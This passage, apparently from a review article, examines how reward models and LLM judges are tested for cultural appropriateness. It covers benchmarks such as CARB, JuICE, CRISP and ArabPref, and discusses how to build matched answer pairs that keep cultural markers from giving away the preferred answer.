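The trained Qwen model beat Qwen3 235B, an untrained model more than thirty times its size, which scored 76.0% on the same three languages. Of the four trained models, only Qwen improved much more on cultural questions than on general ones. The other three gained about as much on M-RewardBench as on CARB, so they may have become better judges in general.

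The training data also seem to matter more than the method. RM-R1, another reward model based on Qwen 7B, scored 54.6% on CARB at first and 75.5% after the researchers retrained it on comparable data, so Think-as-Locals itself adds only about three points. About 45% of the training pairs came from material that Zhang and colleagues had set aside while building CARB, so any wording that gives away the preferred answers in CARB probably appears in the training pairs too. Some labels are also open to dispute. An appendix reports 72% agreement among annotators on whether CARB's preferred answers were culturally appropriate, while the main text reports 80%.

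Repeating the alterations after training gives more direct evidence. Changing the concept now affected the model's scores more than before, and surface changes affected them less, especially when the model wrote out its criteria.

In one published case, the question is which observation about Chinese etiquette is the most accurate. One answer says that guests invited to someone's home are usually punctual. The other says that they often come a little late, because being too punctual seems overeager. Both answers refer to Chinese culture. The untrained Qwen model chose lateness, calling that answer more culturally faithful and detailed. The trained model chose punctuality, the preferred answer, after weighting its criteria at 60% for accuracy, 30% for relevance and 10% for completeness.

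Those criteria aren't specific to any culture or subject. They may have stopped the model from rewarding an interesting explanation, but it still had to know when Chinese guests arrive to apply them, and a model that has never learned the custom can't get it from the criteria.

### Markers as clues to the language

Cultural markers can mislead researchers as well as reward models. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news items about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. A language model then picked out cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and the Moon Festival, and rated each marker's relevance to the three cultures from 1 to 7. On average, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the culture linked to the text's language than for the other two.

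That looks like evidence that the models had adapted to each culture. To check, Feng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the original language from a single marker:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original marker | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The first drop is unsurprising, because a word in Chinese characters reveals its language regardless of meaning. The second is more informative, since it shows that names of people, places and institutions supplied much of the remaining signal. Some signal remained without them, and names are a real part of culture, so the markers did carry some cultural content. But the classifier used isolated markers, which came from only 6.6% of the stories and news items. The experiment shows how easily markers reveal a language, but it can't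 show whether a story's events would make sense to readers in France or China.

Deleting a list of words can leave other markers in place, as another of their experiments shows. Feng and colleagues deleted names and openly gendered words from stories and tested whether a classifier could still tell if the main character was male or female. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for English stories fell from 0.999 to 0.634. The score for French stories fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because French adjectives and participles still showed the character's gender. The maker of an evaluation set should therefore train a classifier on the edited answers to check whether the markers are gone.

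### What local readers object to

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked people why a text with the right cultural markers can feel wrong. Seven models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, set in five African communities: the Kikuyu and the Luo of Kenya, the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the AmaXhosa of South Africa's Eastern Cape, and Xichangana speakers from around Maputo in Mozambique. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest in English. Nineteen people from these communities marked the words and parts of pictures that influenced them, scored each story from 0 to 100, and discussed their reasons in focus groups.

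The readers judged that 86% of the markers in the text and 74% of those in the pictures fit their culture. Yet stories averaged only 57 to 76 in four of the communities and 24.5 among the Xichangana readers. Ochieng and colleagues identified eight ways stories went wrong.

| Problem | What readers found |
|---|---|
| Substitution | *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
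| Hallucination | *Umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, described as a food |
| Forced insertion | One Kikuyu name "thrown in" among details from other cultures |
| Norm violation | A man wearing a hat to a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful in Mozambique |
| Wrong register | Fluent Portuguese with verb forms typical of Brazil |
| Text and picture in conflict | Different settings, identities or practices in each |
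| Stereotyping | The same narrow visual clichés |
| Omission | A story that "anybody from any culture could narrate" |

A rule that counted markers would reward *sadza*, *umxhentso* and the Kikuyu name, the details that annoyed readers. Removing all markers would not solve the problem, because readers also disliked stories that had nothing wrong in them but omitted cultural detail and could have happened anywhere.

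Five LLM judges then scored the same stories with the same rubric. The table gives the range across the five.

| Community | Number of readers | Readers' average score | Judges' correlation with readers | Judges' average minus readers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
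| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

The low correlations are partly due to the human ratings. Only two people rated the AmaXhosa stories, and the Xichangana readers gave nearly everything a low score, which left little variation for a judge to match. It is much harder to attribute the judges' overrating of the Xichangana stories to the readers. Register may be one reason. A judge trained mainly on Brazilian Portuguese might accept a Brazilian verb form that is out of place in Maputo, though Ochieng and colleagues didn't test this. An evaluator who had checked the judges only on the Luo stories would have trusted them in Mozambique, where their scores were far too high.

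### Noticing a regional word and misreading it

A model can also associate a marker with the right place and still get its meaning wrong. *Tudou* means potato in mainland China but can mean peanut in Taiwan. If a Taiwanese user asks which *tudou* to serve with beer, a model might correctly identify the setting as Taiwan, mention a night market and still recommend a recipe for fried potatoes.

*RegioZH* (2026) tests how well models interpret such local vocabulary across regional varieties of Chinese. It compares 11 models: five built mainly for Chinese, two for Southeast Asia and four general ones from outside China. It also tests five of the 11 with two kinds of added instruction, one that gives the model an expert role and one that tells it to reason explicitly about the regional cues.

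Comparing answers with and without such instructions helps separate two faults. If a model gets *tudou* right once the prompt draws attention to Taiwan, it had learned the local meaning but failed to use the cue. If it still answers "potato", it probably hasn't learned that meaning. *RegioZH* rightly does not treat such changes as evidence of what was in a model's training data.

### Pairs matched for markers

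A set's maker can test for all this with pairs in which both answers have the same markers and only the substance differs. The birthday question shows how to write one. A first draft might be:

- **Preferred:** Greet Grandfather Li, wish him a long life, stay for the longevity noodles and give him some good tea.
- **Dispreferred:** Give him a nice clock.

The preferred answer has all the markers and is much longer. The maker's first step is to copy everything except the gift into the dispreferred answer, which now ends "and give him a nice clock". The next is to look at the words that still differ. Tea is itself a marker of China and a clock isn't, so a model could still choose the more Chinese-looking gift. A sweater solves this:

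- **Preferred:** Greet Grandfather Li, wish him a long life, stay for the longevity noodles and give him a new sweater.
- **Dispreferred:** Greet Grandfather Li, wish him a long life, stay for the longevity noodles and give him a new clock.

Native speakers should then confirm that the sweater is suitable, that the clock isn't, and that the rest sounds natural in both.

If clocks appear only in wrong answers, a model can still learn to reject any answer with a clock in it. The maker can prevent this by adding a second question, "Which present should I avoid?", with the same sweater and clock as options, so that the clock is the preferred answer. A model that ignores the question and always rejects clocks will then get only one of the two items right.

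Matched pairs test whether a model can recognise the substance at all, but a model that gives markers too much weight may still pass them. In the formula above, even the model with b = 1.5 narrowly favours the preferred answer when both answers have markers. To detect such a model, the maker needs a third version in which only the dispreferred answer has markers. The preferred answer could be "Greet him, wish him well, stay for the meal and give him a new sweater", paired with the clock answer that mentions Grandfather Li and the noodles. A model that scores well on the original pairs but below 50% on these is choosing by markers.

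Some items are hard to match. In the grandmother item, *mano* is the name of the right gesture, so a wrong answer that includes the word has to misuse it, as in "Do the *mano* by shaking her hand". This mistake is like calling a dance a food, and an item built on it tests whether the model knows what the word means. Both answers could instead leave out the word and describe the gestures.

Answers can also become so similar that no custom separates them. One of CARB's English items is a question about how to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The preferred answer thanks the colleague, mentions other commitments and says "I'd love to join another time". One of the dispreferred answers also thanks the colleague and says "maybe I can join next time". Reward models that write verdicts gave the answers nearly equal scores, which Zhang and colleagues count as a failure,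 but many English speakers would probably score them nearly equally too. Dataset builders can guard against this by asking a native speaker to say in one sentence what is wrong with the dispreferred answer, and dropping the pair if the speaker can't.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Even on matched pairs, a model that guesses will be right half the time. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) addresses this by having models explain themselves. It uses four sets of situations, including a new one, SpecNorm, about the customs of particular ethnic, religious and regional groups. Ten models answered 1,000 items from each set twice, once with only a verdict or label and once with free text that gave reasons or advice. GPT-5 then judged the free text by a different criterion for each set.

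| Set | What the explanation must do | Models' scores (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Include every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Reflect the group's own norm, not a general one | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA | Explain what a cultural symbol means and apply it | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

The CASA rule is the most useful for catching superficially fluent answers. A reply fails if it ignores the symbol, misreads it or gives only superficial advice. To pass on the birthday question, a model would have to explain why a clock is a bad present and then recommend something else.

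Vo and Koyejo conclude that label-only tests overestimate cultural competence, but their evidence is mixed. On a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight, models scored 0.74 when they also explained their answers and 0.67 when they gave only labels. Explanations scored low partly because the grading is strict. On NormAd, for example, an explanation fails if it leaves out any essential part of the norm, even if everything in it is true. Vo and Koyejo also argue that the four qualities are separate skills, but they measured each one on a different set, so a low score for specificity could just mean that SpecNorm is hard.

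Free-text responses also bring back the problem of fluent writing. Three people checked 400 of the responses, and GPT-5's marks correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. In about a quarter of the 78 cases of strong disagreement, length had been mistaken for coherence. Adjusting for length improved agreement.

The maker of an evaluation set could get most of the benefit by adding the question "Why is the other answer wrong?" to each matched pair. Native speakers would write the correct reasons in advance. For the birthday item, the reason is that "giving a clock" sounds like the phrase for attending a dying parent. A model that chose the sweater and explained that old people feel the cold would get the point for its choice but not for its reason.

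## Checks of automatic judges and of what the scores predict

When a model writes out its reasons or a full answer, its score usually depends on whether an LLM judge can tell a fitting answer from an unfitting one.

### Finding the errors that native speakers find

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether LLM judges detect cultural errors in long answers. It covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Three models wrote 1,050 answers of up to 400 words each, consisting of stories, creative ideas and how-to advice, in English and in each country's main language. Another model then corrected the grammar so that language mistakes would not obscure the cultural errors.

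Two native speakers from a group of 44 read each answer and highlighted whatever seemed wrong. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. The native speakers then checked the highlights, and the researchers kept an error only if every human checker accepted it. This left 7,470 errors.

The researchers call an error *thin* if a reader could look it up or correct it by rule, and *thick* if noticing it requires a feel for the culture. The table shows the share of errors that the six best judges found in five of the seven cultural and linguistic types.

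| Type of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Language mistake (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybean to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| Factual mistake (thin) | A degree course that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope (thick) | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as another term for Islamic study | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in a Javanese house, where it suggests spirits and death | 25–55% |
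| Missing context (thick) | A football fan in a Seoul sports bar gripping a soda, when nearly everyone drinks beer | 19–31% |

*JuICE* summarises each judge's performance with three numbers. *Precision* is the share of the judge's highlights that match a recorded error, and *recall* is the share of recorded errors that the judge found. *F1* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

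The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 46%, a recall of 55% and an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 raised fewer false alarms but found only 36% of the errors, for an F1 of 0.44.

A perfect score of 1 is not a realistic standard, because the recorded errors are not a complete list and some "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody marked. Native speakers also disagreed with each other, rejecting between 13% and 36% of the errors the other had marked, depending on the country and language.

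LLM judges also helped to write the answer key. The published counts imply that native speakers themselves marked at most about half of the 7,470 errors. Including errors found by models could favour judges from the same model families, so the researchers also scored the judges on only the errors that people had found. No judge found more than 48% of those. The best F1 on this part was 0.26, but this understates the judges' performance, because a judge lost precision whenever it flagged a valid error that only a model had spotted.

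The judges' F1 scores, averaged over 14 models, ranged from 0.21 on the American answers to 0.42 on the Bengali ones. This gap probably reflects the types of error in the answers rather than how well the judges know each country. The Bengali answers contained many plain language mistakes, which judges find easily, while 70% of the errors that people marked in the American answers were thick. Using a local model as the judge didn't help. EXAONE 4.5, a model specialised for Korean, scored 0.24 on the Korean answers, compared with 0.48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

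Giving the judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each error type raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%, so its F1 hardly changed. When the examples showed only thin errors, it got worse at finding four of the five thick types. Instructions that focus on factual mistakes may therefore make a judge less likely to find other kinds of error.

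The most worrying weakness for culture tests is that judges rarely detect missing context, so they will give overly high scores to bland advice that would suit any country. Readers in the study of African communities complained about stories that were generic in this way.

Finding an error in a long text is harder than choosing between two short answers, though, and a judge that can't find the error might still pick the better answer. The native speakers were also a narrow group. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men.

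### Giving the judge the answer

An evaluator can make the judge's task easier by including the preferred answer or a statement of the custom in its instructions. For example, if the instructions mention the Chinese taboo on giving clocks, the judge can mark down an answer that suggests a clock even without prior knowledge of the taboo.

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this method for NormCompass, a test with 222 scenarios that each depend on an unstated custom. In one, German colleagues give someone a farewell present, and the custom is to open it in front of them. GPT-5.6 Sol is given the custom and grades each answer from 1 to 5. On a sample of 100 answers, its grades correlated at 0.75 with those of human annotators, and two annotators' grades correlated at 0.71 with each other.

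The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the annotators, like the judge, had been given the custom, so the comparison shows only that the judge applies a stated rule much as people do. It provides no evidence that the rule is right, or that the judge would have known it without being told.

Giving an automatic judge a reference answer can cause several kinds of error. If the reference is wrong, the judge will mark down correct answers. Native speakers rejected 15% of the pairs that Gemini drafted for ArabPref's test, which suggests that unchecked references can be wrong. If a question has several appropriate answers, the judge may penalise those that differ from the reference. It may also overlook anything the reference doesn't mention.

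*JuICE* measures this last problem. For 210 of its answers, the researchers had a documented custom on which the question was based. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the custom and asked whether the answer conveyed it. The 98 answers that Gemini passed still contained an average of 6.1 errors each, compared with 8.6 in the answers it failed.

One of the passed answers claimed that Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Gemini accepted this as consistent with the documented fact that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. The Korean annotators marked it as wrong because they knew of no such desserts.

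Users' questions don't come with a reference, which is a further problem for developers who train chat models. Yuan and colleagues tried to solve it by using the reference only to prepare the training data. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the custom, had it grade many answers, and turned the grades into pairs. They then trained small reward models on the pairs without including the custom.

In a test of the reward models, each one chose the best of 16 answers by the same chat model. The chosen answers were graded on NormCompass and on CultureForest, an earlier test by some of the same researchers.

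| How the answer was chosen | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| By the CRISP reward model, 4B | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| By Skywork V2, 4B | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| By INF-ORM, 70B | 3.83 | 55.4 |

The NormCompass result is partly circular, since GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled CRISP's training pairs and graded the test. CultureForest uses a different automatic judge, so the gain of 3.3 points there is better evidence. All seven general reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest, including INF-ORM, which is more than 17 times the size of CRISP's larger model.

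The researchers also tested reward models on sets of three answers that were similar in style and length: one that followed the custom, one that avoided the issue and one that politely advised the opposite. General reward models often scored the first above the second but were much less reliable at scoring it above the third. For the German farewell, they scored the advice to thank everyone warmly and open the present later in private above the answer that followed the custom. The CRISP models did better, though the comparison probably favours them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the 71 of 100 sets that it ranked as intended.

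These results don't isolate the effect of giving a system the custom, because the systems that are given it also differ in other ways. When Yuan and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3 4B with different rewards, its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.69 with the CRISP reward model, which isn't given the custom. The score rose to 3.86 when they added a second model that is given the custom and checks whether the chat model's stated reasons reflect it. But it fell to 3.08 with CuSiR, which combines three judgements, only one of which is made with the custom provided.

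A cleaner experiment would have one judge grade the same answers twice, with and without the reference, and compare both sets of grades with those of native speakers who hadn't seen the reference.

### Two measures that disagree

Jais's Arabic results on ArabPref showed that training can improve a model's written answers while barely changing its choices among supplied answers. The table below gives the English results, which include much stronger models for comparison. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the written answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and language. The two trained models have 7 billion parameters each and were trained with DPO on pairs from both ArabPref and CARE.

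| Model | Cultural grade | Average of three grades | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais, before training | 3.41 | 3.74 | 49.6% |
| Jais, after training | 4.39 | 4.60 | 53.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, after training | 4.38 | 4.18 | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.80 | 4.71 | 75.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.75 | 4.76 | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 74.8% |

Training closed 73% of the gap between Jais and Claude Sonnet 4 in GPT-4o's average grade, but only 16% of the gap in multiple-choice score. The trained Jais and Qwen models have almost the same cultural grade, although Qwen chose the right option 15 percentage points more often. Of the three large models, Claude has the highest grades but the lowest multiple-choice score, though it is only about five questions behind DeepSeek.

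A difference in subject matter can't explain much of this, because Liang and colleagues built both tests from the same combinations of country and aspect.

Leniency may be part of the explanation. GPT-4o's instructions allow a 4 for an answer with minor cultural inaccuracies, and a judge that overlooks errors will give many 4s and 5s. This would help explain why the strong models score close together near the top of the scale. But a judge that was equally lenient to all models would also have raised Jais's grades before training. Leniency could explain Jais's improvement only if GPT-4o were lenient towards something Jais acquired in training.

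That could be Gemini's style, which the training answers share with the reference answers that GPT-4o sees when it grades cultural appropriateness.

The published grades suggest that GPT-4o did not separate culture from general quality very well. Liang and colleagues report 54 sets of grades for the smaller models, covering different training methods and both languages. In 51 of them, the grade for general quality is between 0.11 and 0.27 points above the cultural grade. GPT-4o may have based both grades on a single overall judgment. Or an answer that describes a custom incorrectly may get lower grades on both, since general quality includes factual accuracy.

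The difference between producing and recognising an answer could also matter, although the trained Jais is unusual in writing well but choosing badly. Models in the Igbo test recognised far more than they could explain. When writing freely, a model can give safe advice such as "Greet the elders first and accept the coffee", which would be acceptable in most Arab countries. In the multiple-choice questions, two of the wrong options usually come from other Arab countries, so the model has to distinguish Jordan's customs from Kuwait's, for example. Both scores could therefore be accurate if Jais has learned good manners for the region but few national differences. Small models may also be bad at replying with a single letter, which training on full answers doesn't teach.

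Style and safe advice together seem the most plausible explanation. Another result gives reason to distrust the 1-to-5 grades in particular, because GPT-4o ranked two models in the opposite order when it compared their answers directly. In Arabic, it gave Jais trained on both datasets an average grade of 4.34, and Jais trained on CARE alone 3.71. But in direct comparisons, it preferred the CARE-only model 49.6% of the time and the other 42.6%. The CARE-only model also scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice questions, by 45.6% to 43.1%.

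Liang and colleagues defend the grades by comparing them with those of native speakers. They report these rank correlations, all above 0.60:

| | Cultural appropriateness | General quality | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Agreement is weakest for cultural appropriateness, the quality ArabPref is meant to test. A correlation of 0.67 means the two rankings share about 45% of their variation (0.67²), which is too little to trust the grade of any single answer. It may be enough to compare two models over hundreds of answers, because random errors largely cancel out, but only a large difference would be convincing.

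A correlation between automatic and human grades over a mixed sample can't rule out errors that favour one model's style, and such errors don't cancel out. It can't detect leniency either, because adding a point to every automatic grade would leave it unchanged. For example, automatic judges' scores for the Xichangana stories correlated moderately with the readers' scores but were far too high. The native speakers who checked ArabPref's grades came from Egypt, Syria, Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and Tunisia, so their agreement is weak evidence that the grades are accurate for Somalia or Djibouti, where annotators had rejected most of the drafted pairs.

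GPT-4o gave almost the same grades when Liang and colleagues ran it three times on 200 answers, with an agreement coefficient of 0.95. This rules out chance as a major source of error, but a judge with a fixed bias would be just as consistent. Native speakers could check for such a bias by grading answers from the trained Jais and Claude without knowing which model wrote them.

### Whether a score predicts anything else

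Zhang and colleagues examined whether a reward model's score on CARB, a culture test, or on M-RewardBench, the translated test of general abilities, predicts how well chat models trained with it will do. Developers can use this information when choosing a reward model. The two tests can rank reward models differently. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts, INF-ORM scores higher than DeepSeek V3 on M-RewardBench (90.4% to 87.9%) but lower on CARB (70.7% to 74.2%).

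In the first experiment, chat models wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 20 reward models picked one. The reward models' ranking by the quality of the answers they picked closely matched their ranking on CARB, but only weakly matched their ranking on M-RewardBench.

In the second, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on three sets. INCLUDE has questions on regional knowledge with a definite right answer, while BLEnD and OMGEval have open-ended questions.

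They measured the link with r², the share of the variation in the trained models' performance that a straight-line fit to the reward models' scores explains. The r² was above 0.6 for CARB and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench. The sentence reporting the higher figure prints "CARE" instead of "CARB", evidently a misprint, since the abstract attributes the finding to CARB and the experiment was designed to test CARB.

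With only 17 reward models, the strength of the link is uncertain. An observed r² of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. CARB can probably help a developer avoid a poor reward model, but it may not identify the better of two good ones.

GPT-4o also wrote many of CARB's questions and checked CARB's answers, and it later graded the trained models' answers to BLEnD and OMGEval. A reward model that favored the same kind of writing as GPT-4o could therefore have done well on CARB and also produced chat models that GPT-4o rated highly. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's ratings and those of native annotators, but GPT-4o was given a human reference answer.

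Shared taste is unlikely to explain the whole result. Zhang and colleagues report the strong link across all their tasks, and INCLUDE is scored on the final answer, so GPT-4o's taste doesn't affect those scores. A general preference for good writing should also have produced some link with M-RewardBench, but they found almost none. CARB seems to measure something about culture that a translated general test misses.

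Other results suggest that a gain on one culture test may not carry over to another. After Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with a general Skywork reward model, its score rose from 3.27 to 3.52 on NormCompass and from 73.1 to 76.7 on CulShield, a yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge. But its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. The fall was just as large when the researchers counted only valid answers, so bad formatting did not cause it.

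All these experiments measure later performance with test scores. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to measuring what users care about by having people choose between replies from a trained and an untrained model. Evaluators could have people compare replies from models that score high and low on a paired-answer test in the same way, using questions that people in the culture had asked for their own reasons.
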